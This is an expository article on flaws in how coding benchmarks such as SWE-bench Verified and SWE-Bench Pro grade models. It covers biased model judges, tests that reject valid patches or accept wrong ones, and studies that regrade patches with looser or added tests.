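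Judges can also reward length. Li, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as a judge, was more likely to overrate long answers with invented details than their keyword criteria were, because the criteria check for the concepts a useful answer must mention. They do not say how many points a wordy model gains this way. Keyword criteria can also misjudge answers, since a wrong answer may contain the expected word and a correct one may use another.

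Models used as judges may also favour their own answers. Shah and colleagues compared the scores that six models gave their own answers with the scores that other models gave the same answers. Two of the six favoured their own answers by a barely statistically significant margin when they weren't given the accepted answer, and none did when they were given it. This doesn't rule out a small bias, and Shah and colleagues didn't test whether models favour answers from their own model family.

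In the results from Alebachew and colleagues, each judge even scored the other model's answers higher than its own. On questions related to the project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own answers an average of 5.88 out of 10 and GPT-4o's answers 6.77, while GPT-4o gave its own answers 7.08 and Claude's 7.21. Claude's average therefore differed by 1.33 points between the two judges, which a benchmark with a single judge would not have shown. That difference is larger than the drop in Claude's average on questions posted after its training data ended.

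The reliability of model judges also varies by task. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that model judges' agreement with people ranged from nearly human to unusable across three software engineering datasets. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. Even the best, GPT-4 Turbo, often misjudged whether code was correct. It is safer to run tests on answers that are mostly code and keep model judges for explanations.

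### Questions about a whole repository

Many questions concern one particular project, such as where it validates a setting or why it delays a calculation. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 720 such questions for *SWE-QA*, covering 15 Python repositories, 12 of them from SWE-bench. They used a language model to extract 127,415 questions from GitHub issues, sorted them into types, and generated new questions of each type from the code. A model drafted the reference answers with help from experts, who then revised them. The experts changed about 42 of the 267 words in an average answer, so most of the wording probably still comes from the model.

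Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each answer on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, with up to 20 points for each. GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 out of 100 without seeing any of the code. More than half of those points came from relevance and clarity, while it got only 9.6 of 20 for correctness and 7.4 for completeness. A fluent guess can therefore get a fairly high total, and the correctness score is a better measure of whether the model understood the project.

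Three engineers graded GPT-5.1's answers under five setups. They ranked the setups in the same order as the judge, but with larger gaps between the scores. Letting the model explore the code with OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, raised its score by 9.4 points according to the judge and 15.9 according to the engineers, so the judge understated how much access to the code helped.

To find questions that require the code, *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 26 little-known repositories and discarded questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered well without seeing the code. On the remaining 260 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13 points higher as an agent exploring the code than when it answered directly. Some of that gap is due to the selection, which removed many questions the model could answer directly. Claude Code, a coding agent from the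 same company, drafted the reference answers, so they may favour Claude's style even though people revised them.

A project's documentation can reveal the answers to questions about its repository, just as a copied solution does for an exercise. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) therefore removes the documentation and compares models under three conditions, to separate reading the code from remembering text about it. Familiar names in a repository also help agents. When *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) replaced the names in three SWE-QA repositories, agents had to spend substantially more effort exploring the code.

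A more detailed label can make grading less dependent on style. *RepoProbe* (2026) takes 500 questions from GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to each project, rewrites them to make sense on their own, and gives each a checklist. A judge can then check specific points instead of comparing two long answers overall.

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests models in conversations about real codebases. As *ReConMem* (2026) describes it, one model plays a user with a question from a GitHub issue, the model under test explores the repository and replies, and a third model judges the conversation. The judge checks technical correctness and a list of conditions that would satisfy the user, so the benchmark doesn't have to treat one stored reply as the only right answer. A recent release has 274 issues in seven languages, and people have reviewed the conditions. The simulated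 user can still affect the score, because a user that supplies a missing detail makes the task easier than one that just says the fix didn't work. Results with different simulated users are therefore not directly comparable.

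## Tests that demand more than the task states

Hidden tests run the code regardless of how the answer is worded, so they avoid the main weakness of keyword criteria and model judges. But most coding benchmarks take their tests from the pull request that fixed the issue. The developers who wrote those tests already had a fix and wanted to confirm it worked. They had no reason to allow for other solutions and could freely use names and messages they had just invented.

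A grader has to hide some things from the model. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes fair hidden tests from unfair hidden requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, the grader can test it on a JSON file the model has never seen, but should not also test it on YAML, which the task doesn't mention. The tests for the Django username fix are fair in this sense because they check only which names Django accepts.

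### A missing function name and two missing issues

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. In the issue behind the task pylint-dev__pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code that give the intended type of a value. The user shows a class with the argument `a: str = None` and asks for `a : String` in the diagram. The issue contains nothing about how to organise the code.

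The developers' fix for pylint-4551 added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and one of the new test files imports that function by name. If a model reads the type hints correctly but gives its function another name, Python stops with an ImportError before running any test in the file, and the patch fails. OpenAI reports that many valid solutions fail this way. To avoid this problem, SWE-bench discarded tasks whose first test run produced an ImportError, but pylint-4551 passed both that filter and the engineers' screening for SWE-bench Verified.

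The tests for sympy__sympy-18199 cover more work than the task statement describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task statement contains the text of a single issue, which is that the function omits the solution zero when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The pull request closed this issue and two others, and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

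OpenAI calls tests like pylint's "narrow" and tests like SymPy's "wide". It audited 138 hard Verified tasks and found narrow tests in 35.5% of them and wide tests in 18.8%. The pylint task would be fair if its statement gave the function's name. The SymPy task needs either the other two requests added to its statement or their tests removed.

Many of the unstated details are much smaller than a function. The table shows four from Verified, taken from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) and *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026).

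| Task | What the issue asks for | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| django-16667 | A date field should not crash when someone submits an enormous year, month or day | The field returns exactly "0-0-0" |
| django-11790 | A username field should again include its maximum length in the web page | The length is stored as the number 255, although the text "255" produces the same page |
| astropy-13033 | An error should tell the user which columns are missing | The error has one exact wording |
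| pylint-4661 | Pylint should store its data where the XDG standard puts it, under `~/.local/share` | Pylint uses the cache directory instead |

In pylint-4661, a model fails the tests because it follows the instructions in the issue. None of the top 30 submissions to the Verified ranking resolved this task.

### Detecting overly strict tests from the text

It is hard to prove that a test is too strict. A patch that fails may be wrong, or it may be correct and rejected, and the test result is the same. Someone has to compare the patch with an informally worded issue. Aggarwal and Hu tried to automate that judgment. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to imagine competent developers who know the repository and have read the task statement but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every correct fix they might write pass the fail-to-pass tests? Each model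 answers on a four-point scale:

1. The tests check what the statement describes, almost word for word.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of exception.
3. The tests check visible behaviour but insist on one of several valid choices, such as an exact message or order.
4. The tests check how the developer wrote the fix, for example through a private function, an internal value or a new name that the statement does not mention.

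A task is flagged if both models rate it 3 or 4. The models see the task statement and the changes to the tests, but not the repository or the reference solution. Showing them the reference solution made them agree more often but did not measurably improve their accuracy.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the judges on 206 tasks that they had not used to develop the instructions. Of these, 112 were known to have overly strict tests. OpenAI had left 67 out of SWE-bench Verified because all three annotators said the tests might reject valid solutions. The other 45 came from SWE-Bench Pro, and another team later repaired their narrow tests for SWE-Bench Pro Verified. The remaining 94 tasks counted as fine because all three annotators had approved the tests and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved the task, with differing patches. Together, Claude and GPT flagged 89% of the strict tasks and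 4% of the fine ones. Claude alone had the same rates, while GPT alone flagged 94% of the strict tasks and 18% of the fine ones.

These were clear cases, and nobody has measured how accurate the judges are on borderline ones. The tests for the four wrongly flagged tasks did depend on details the statement left open, such as the order of a list, but nearly every agent happened to choose what the tests required. A flag therefore means that some reasonable solution would fail, even if few of the agents' solutions do.

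On the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (35%). If they catch 89% of strict tasks and wrongly flag 4% of fine ones across all of Verified, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and the true share is also about 23%. The figure for Pro is less certain because the judges found only 78% of the known strict tasks there, and no set of Pro tasks known to be fine exists for measuring false flags. The true share for Pro would be about 42% with a false-flag rate of 4%, and 32% with a rate of 15%. Judging every task, including the validation ones, cost $94.

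The top 30 submissions resolved an average of 31% of Verified's flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The average submission failed about 81 of the 117 flagged tasks and 46 of the other 383, so less than a quarter of the tasks accounted for almost two-thirds of the failures. The judges flag hard tasks more often, but difficulty doesn't explain the gap, as shown in the table, which groups the tasks by the engineers' estimates of how long a fix would take.

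| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Flagged | Resolved, if flagged | Resolved, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The agents did better on unflagged tasks estimated to take more than an hour than on flagged tasks estimated to take less than 15 minutes. This doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, since the judges could have flagged tasks that are hard in some way the time estimates don't reflect.

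### Loosening the tests and grading again

Aggarwal and Hu therefore changed the tests and graded the same patches again. From the top 30 submissions, they collected every patch that had failed a flagged task's fail-to-pass tests but passed all of its pass-to-pass tests. This gave 2,186 patches on 108 tasks, or 90% of failed patches on flagged tasks. On tasks that neither judge flagged, only 51% of failed patches met this condition, so failed patches on flagged tasks broke existing features less often.

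Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It saw the judges' comments, the task statement and the reference solution, but none of the agents' patches. It was told to loosen only requirements that the task statement did not specify, and to decline if it disagreed with the judges. For django-11790, it replaced the check for the stored number 255 with a check that the web page contains `maxlength="255"`. A new test counted as valid if the unrepaired code still failed it, while the reference solution and the patches that had passed before still passed. The model declined for 15 tasks and produced valid tests for the other 93, typically by changing 11 lines.

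With the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. On django-11790, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed, and on pylint-4661 all 30 did.

Weakening a test lets more patches pass, even if the test was fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told the model that the tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway. In two further runs, they withheld the judges' comments and let the model decline.

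| Tasks | Instruction to the editing model | Failed patches | Passed after loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | Use the judges' comments; may decline | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged by both judges | No comments; may decline | 2,186 | 49% |
| Flagged by neither judge | Must loosen one requirement | 417 | 29% |
| Flagged by neither judge | No comments; may decline | 417 | 0% |

Most of the passes in the forced control came from five tasks. On the other 74, only 8% of the patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu read some of the patches from those five and found that in four of the tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test was right to check. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks because the model that left every control test unchanged was also one of the two judges, so the result partly repeats that model's earlier judgment.

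If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. These gains are upper bounds, because a wrong patch can pass a test that has become too weak. The procedure checks that a loosened test rejects the unrepaired code, but not that it rejects wrong patches. For example, the loosened test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any absolute path that contains "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, although nothing in the issue supports that location.

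The experiment gives a rough estimate of the rejection rate *r*. The average submission resolved 372 tasks and would gain about 44. If all 416 patches are correct, the original tests rejected 44 of them, which makes *r* about 0.11. Subtracting the forced control's 29% from the 61% gives a cruder, more cautious estimate of about 23 tasks gained per submission and an *r* of 0.06. The submissions date from May 2025 to February 2026, and newer models may make different choices.

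### Pull requests that do not match their issues

Some hidden requirements arise when a script pairs a pull request with an issue, as happened with sympy-18199. Wang and colleagues read the issue, the pull request and the discussions for all 500 Verified tasks and found a mismatch in 68 of them (13.6%). Some of these tasks have more than one kind of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Tasks | Possible effect on grading |
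|---|---|---|
| The pull request was incomplete or introduced a new bug | 30 | The tests expect faulty behaviour or check only part of the solution |
| The pull request did more than the issue asked | 22 | The tests check work that nobody requested |
| Later discussion completed or changed the issue | 18 | The model works from missing or outdated instructions |
| The pull request continued an earlier one | 3 | The code already contains part of the solution |
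| The tests require exact text that the issue lacks | 1 | A correct fix with different wording fails |

Some of these make a task easier. The model has less to do if the code already contains part of the solution, and an incomplete patch can pass tests that cover only part of the solution.

Only one task appears in the last row, although Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 78 Verified tasks because their tests accept only one of several valid choices. The two teams set different thresholds. Wang and colleagues counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for the missing information, whereas the two judges had to flag a task if they could describe one reasonable fix that would fail. Wang and colleagues' standard is more objective, but it misses details that nobody needed to discuss because the developer simply picked an option. The 13.6% therefore probably underestimates the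 share of tasks with overly strict tests.

Mismatches are more common among the tasks that agents fail. There were 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents on the public ranking had resolved, and 14 of them (41%) were mismatched. Of the tasks that more than 100 agents had resolved, 5.7% were mismatched. Wang and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show that the mismatches caused the failures.

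They also built a checker, PAIChecker, which gives several language-model agents different parts of the record to compare and then checks their conclusion against the code. It can catch errors that a search for phrases such as "fixes #24" would miss, such as a SWE-Gym pull request that was accidentally linked to an unrelated issue. On SWE-Gym, PAIChecker correctly judged whether a task was mismatched up to 92% of the time. If mismatches are as common there as in Verified, a checker that approved every task would be right 86% of the time, so PAIChecker's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

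### Hidden names and the ranking of models

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) used a program instead of a model to look for unstated details in five programming languages. The program lists the names, file paths and fixed values that a test relies on, and classifies whether the model attempting the task could have known each one. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the dependencies it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of those that existed.

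Ding examined SWE-Milestone, a benchmark whose tasks, called milestones, build on one another. In 25 of the 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the task statement did not give and that a model could not infer. The parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of the published runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. If the two groups were otherwise equally hard, the missing details caused about 62% of would-be successes to fail.

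A further experiment supports that reading. When Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution, the tests for that part of the code no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. The mechanism is the same as in pylint-4551, where one missing name kept a whole file of tests from running. The experiment also suggests that in most of the 19.4% of runs where the affected parts passed, the agent had reproduced the developers' name, perhaps by guessing it or remembering it from training.

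Ding nevertheless found that removing the affected tests left SWE-Milestone's overall ranking much the same, although those tests had shifted scores within repositories and favoured agents that reproduced the original names. Aggarwal and Hu report that 28 of the 30 Verified submissions would change rank, by up to ten places. Wang and colleagues' result falls between these two. When they removed the 68 mismatched tasks, 84 of 131 agents changed rank, but most moved by only one or two places.

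These results conflict less than they seem to. Ding removed the affected tests, which makes little difference to the ranking if nearly every agent was failing them. Aggarwal and Hu gave credit for patches that passed looser tests, which added between 33 and 60 tasks to each agent's score. That 27-task range is larger than the 24-task gap between first place and sixteenth. Since some of the credited patches are probably wrong, the new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate than the old one.

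Counting how many submissions change rank also overstates the effect, because the 30 submissions' scores fall within a range of 43 tasks and small changes reorder them. The rank correlation between scores before and after regrading is about 0.87, and four of the original top five stay in the top five. GPT-5.2 in the mini-SWE-agent harness would gain the most, 60 tasks, and rise from joint 23rd to joint 14th. Overly strict tests probably do not make a weak agent look like a strong one, but they can easily decide the order of two agents a few points apart.

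### Telling the model what the tests expect

Ding's comparison with four further benchmarks suggests that the number of hidden requirements depends on who wrote the task statements and for what purpose. Hidden requirements affected a third or more of the tasks where the statements were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none where the builders had screened the tasks against their tests or written them for the tests. Release notes tell users what has changed, so they are likely to leave out details that users seldom need, such as the name of an internal function.

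SWE-Bench Pro keeps the developers' tests and gives the model more information. Each problem statement is followed by requirements based on the reference solution and the tests. If a test checks for a particular error message, for example, a requirement gives the exact text. Where a solution needs new or changed public functions or classes, an interface field lists their names, locations, inputs, and outputs.

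One task comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books. The problem statement is a request to use Google Books as a backup source of book information when Amazon has none. The requirements list the web address to use, the file that needs a `stage_from_google_books` function, and the two settings that must both be on before the program uses Google Books. The program must also add new source identifiers to a record's existing list instead of replacing the list. According to the interface field, `fetch_google_book` takes an ISBN-13, a 13-digit book number, and returns the data from Google, or nothing if the request fails.

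Deng and colleagues tested two models with and without the extra fields, at the $2 limit per task.

| Model | All fields | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the model has to choose its own names and behaviour. The difference between the models also shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2, as the formula for grading errors predicts when *r* rises.

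Wrongful rejection is probably not the whole explanation. If the extra fields only prevented wrongful rejection, then the tests rejected about two-thirds of the correct patches written without them. That is possible for new features, whose tests call many newly invented functions, but it is far above the 6% to 11% estimated for Verified. The requirements also make the work easier. For example, a model told to add to the list of sources does not have to notice that replacing the list would destroy data. Separating the two effects would require using looser tests to grade patches written from the problem statement alone.

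The main objection to the fields is that they make the grading fairer by giving away part of the design. The Open Library example specifies files, functions and even the method that should save the data, although Deng and colleagues write that the requirements describe behaviour without prescribing an implementation. A programmer who gets a request like this at work usually has to decide where the new code belongs, what to call it and which existing data it might damage. Deng and colleagues accept that their main results measure how well a model implements a change after receiving "significant details", not how well it resolves ambiguity. A SWE-Bench Pro score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can work from a two-line request.

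Loosening the tests instead leaves those decisions to the model but raises *w*, the chance of accepting a wrong patch. A reasonable compromise is to state in the task only what a user or another program would have to know, such as a public function's name or a required file format, and to loosen any test that checks more internal details. For pylint-4551, the test would check the finished diagram instead of importing `get_annotation`.

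Extra fields do not remove all the hidden requirements either. The judges flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks even though they could read the requirements and interfaces. Of those flags, 45% were for the most serious category, compared with 33% of the flags on Verified. The added text can also contradict the tests. In one Pro task that OpenAI examined, the example of correct output in the task statement begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that copies the example exactly fails.

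*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a benchmark for which a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the task statements. The model received the commit messages, the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and all the changes to the tests. It did not see the reference solution, so it could not copy the design from there, but the tests also reveal some of the design. Although the model had seen the tests, 22.7% of the statements were rewritten in a later review.

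For about one task in five, neither of two models succeeded in 16 attempts from the original statement. The builders kept such tasks as "hard but fair" if the reference solution passed the tests and model-based checks found no gap in the statement. Some may be that hard, but the reference solution would pass its own tests however strict they were, so the evidence that these tasks are fair comes almost entirely from the model-based checks. On Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that no top submission had solved.

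## Tests that accept wrong or incomplete solutions

Tests written to confirm one fix can also be too weak, because developers have little reason to check for mistakes that only a different fix would contain.

One SWE-Bench Pro task, taken from the web forum program NodeBB, asks for a change that lets people register with an invitation token and no email address. The task's two tests both supply an email address, so neither checks the requested behaviour. The developers had apparently edited existing tests to match a function's new arguments, without adding any for the new behaviour. The edited tests still count as fail-to-pass because their arguments don't match the old code. A patch that changes the arguments but still requires an email address could therefore pass.

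Tests can also require incorrect behavior. In a Pro task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the developers' first version of a "not in this list" check did the same thing as the "in this list" check. The tests require that faulty result, so they accept a patch with the same bug and reject a correct one.

### How a wrong patch passes

Suppose a shop's code has a function that converts a price from text to a number, and an issue reports that it crashes on "1,200". The reference solution deletes every comma before converting the text. The developers add one test, which checks that "1,200" gives 1200. One model's patch (A) deletes only the first comma, and another's (B) deletes only commas that separate groups of three digits.

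| Input | Reference solution | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "950" (old test) | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| "1,200" (new test) | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| "1,200,000" (no test) | 1200000 | Crash | 1200000 |
| "12,00" (no test) | 1200 | 1200 | Crash |

The benchmark counts the issue as resolved with either patch. Patch A is wrong, because it still crashes on larger prices with commas. Patch B also behaves differently from the reference solution, because it rejects misplaced commas, as in "12,00". The issue doesn't mention such input, and since "12,00" means twelve in many countries, rejecting it may be better than charging a hundred times too much.

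A new test for either of the last two inputs would lower the score if it required the reference solution's answer, but only the test for "1,200,000" would be fair. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) that extra tests can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. A drop in the score is therefore not evidence that the new tests are right. Aggarwal and Hu note that one wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak, but someone still has to establish that the patch is wrong.

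### More inputs for HumanEval

Adding tests to catch wrong solutions is fairly easy for small functions. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, an average of 764 per problem. ChatGPT read each problem's reference solution and wrote about 30 inputs. A program then made around 1,000 more by altering them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran the reference solution and the function written by the model being tested on every input and compared their outputs.

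GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, lost only 4.2 points and moved from just behind ChatGPT to 3.7 points ahead.

To keep the comparison fair, Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote input conditions, such as *n* > 0, for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded inputs that didn't meet them. They also rewrote all the reference solutions after finding faults in 18 of the originals, including one that rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date.

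Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. About 16 well-chosen tests per problem gave GPT-4 a score of 78.0%, close to its score with the full set. The method of choosing tests mattered more than the number. Because a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right, tests chosen to run every branch of the reference solution left GPT-4 at 86.0%. Tests chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes lowered its score to 78.7%.

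### Extra tests for repositories

A function in a large project may need a database, a configuration file or objects from other modules before it can run, so generating inputs at random rarely works. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o find where a new test belonged in the project and write it. They ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Two members of the team then reviewed every case where the results differed.

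One weak test came from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. To resolve the issue, an agent had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, and the developers' test used data with missing values in both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then raised an error if the two no longer had the same length. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one with a value missing only from *x*.

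The team found weak tests in 26 of Verified's 500 tasks. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong. In Lite, they found 23 such tasks, where 170 of the 599 accepted patches (28.4%) were wrong. Another 79 wrong verdicts on Verified, a few of them for the same patches, came from errors in the program that reads the test output. Correcting both faults lowered the leading agent's score from 55.0% to 53.6%, leaving it tied with the runner-up.

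### Differences from the reference solution

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still count as correct. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's whole test suite, except for flaky tests and tests of coding style, on 877 accepted patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' resolve rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One of the failing patches, for Django, encoded session data in a way that the project's existing decoder couldn't handle.

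PatchDiff is a tool for finding faults that no developer had tested for. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, gives GPT-4o-mini both the agent's patch and the reference solution, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times per patch to exclude flaky results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests had not revealed the difference in 215 of those.

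Wang, Pradel and Liu read 77 of the 260 patches alongside the issue and the project's code, rather than treating every difference as an error.

| Verdict | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | SymPy wrongly complains about imaginary coordinates under one setting, and the patch switches off the check for that setting |
| Correct | 4 | The new test uses an input for which the program has no defined behaviour |
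| Undecided | 51 | After someone saves and reloads a Matplotlib figure, the patch leaves its link to the drawing area empty, while the reference solution restores it |

If those 77 are typical and only the 22 count as wrong, about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong and the resolve rates were about 6 points too high. If the 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Better tests alone cannot narrow that range, because the issues don't specify which behaviour the users wanted.

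Wu and colleagues describe earlier work on Java bugs that also shows why people need to read the patches. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. A second look showed that 10 of the 16 were incorrect and the other 6 were false alarms.

### Building wrong patches on purpose

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately wrong patches to find gaps in the tests. GPT-5 first writes extra tests for each task and loosens any that seem tied to the reference solution. A program then finds the nearby lines of code that affect the change or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

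In the second stage, GPT-5 writes altered versions of the reference solution that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. One Astropy task, for example, requires a file reader to ignore capitalization, and the altered version accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". A majority vote of three model judgments determines whether each altered version behaves differently from the reference. GPT-5 then writes a test to catch any wrong version that passes and loosens any test that rejects a correct one.

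Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 Verified submissions. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), spread over half of the benchmark's tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. All 30 submissions changed rank, though the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82.

UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5's first set of tests, which caught wrong patches on 190 tasks. Running the untested lines raised that to 198, and using deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. The small gain from running more lines agrees with the HumanEval result.

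Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had solved, the same method caught wrong or incomplete patches on 97 and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### How many of the rejected patches were wrong

Some of the 2,184 patches were clearly wrong. In one Django task, the "Save as new" button should appear for users who have permission to add records. One agent made it require permission to change records as well, so users who could add records but not change them still couldn't see it.

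In other cases, it is debatable whether the accepted patches are wrong. Another Django task asks for a different way of passing the database password to PostgreSQL. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't, and they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. They do crash on that input, but the request, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

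They checked the added tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 tasks had tests that required something specific to the reference solution. For example, one reference solution shortens a displayed value to 42 characters, and an added test rejected anything longer. They revised or removed these tests before counting the 2,184 patches. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether would give 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

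The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks and doesn't show how many correct patches the tests reject. Yu, Cao and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. They had no category for patches that were actually correct, whereas Wang, Pradel and Liu could not decide on two-thirds of the patches they read. The 19.8% therefore probably overestimates the share of wrong patches, unless the new tests also missed many.

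The results still show how the acceptance rate *w* changes with ability. The table covers five of 29 models that ran in a harness with only a command line. The last column gives the share of each model's failures that the original tests had accepted, assuming the SWE-ABS verdicts are correct.

| Model | Original tests | SWE-ABS tests | Drop in points | Failures originally accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
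| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 | 39% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.8% | 45.8% | 19.0 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 44.6% | 15.2 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 6.4 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 2.4 | 3% |

As expected, the original tests accepted a larger share of the strong models' failures than of the weak models'. They therefore added more points to the strong models' scores, whereas the error formula adds more to the weak models' scores when *w* is the same for every model.

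Weak tests and overly strict tests have partly offsetting effects on scores. The average submission in the SWE-ABS group had 368 accepted patches, and the new tests rejected 73 of them. In a similar group of 30 submissions, Aggarwal and Hu's experiment suggested that overly strict tests denied the average agent credit for 23 to 44 tasks. Correcting for both would give 318 to 339 resolved tasks, or 64% to 68% instead of the reported 74%. If only 11% of accepted patches were wrong, as in the cautious PatchDiff estimate, the corrected score would be 70% to 74%. The average score on Verified could then be nearly right, even though the tests misgrade dozens of patches per agent.

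### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A patch can do everything the issue asks and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or ignore the project's conventions. METR asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches as they would review a real pull request. The patches covered 95 Verified tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

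Maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure to adjust for how much a merge decision depends on the reviewer. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 24 points higher than their adjusted merge rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones. By the unadjusted figures, maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the patches that passed. METR concludes from the adjusted figures that they would have merged about half. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as harsh on an acceptable AI patch as on an acceptable human one, which is plausible because they didn't know whether a person or an AI wrote each patch.

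Only some of these rejections are evidence of weak tests. Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Better tests could catch the first two kinds of fault but not most of the third. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now passed them and fell short only on quality.

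The agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, which is the strongest objection to reading this result as a limit on what they can do. A human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. METR makes this point too. It does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The objection is weaker for patches that failed to fix the reported problem, because the benchmark had already counted those first attempts as successes.

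Unlike in their normal work, maintainers also could not run the project's automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers three projects, one harness and models that are no longer current. METR also found that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

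### Grading code quality directly

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' standards into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They divide their criteria into "blockers", which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch scores a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

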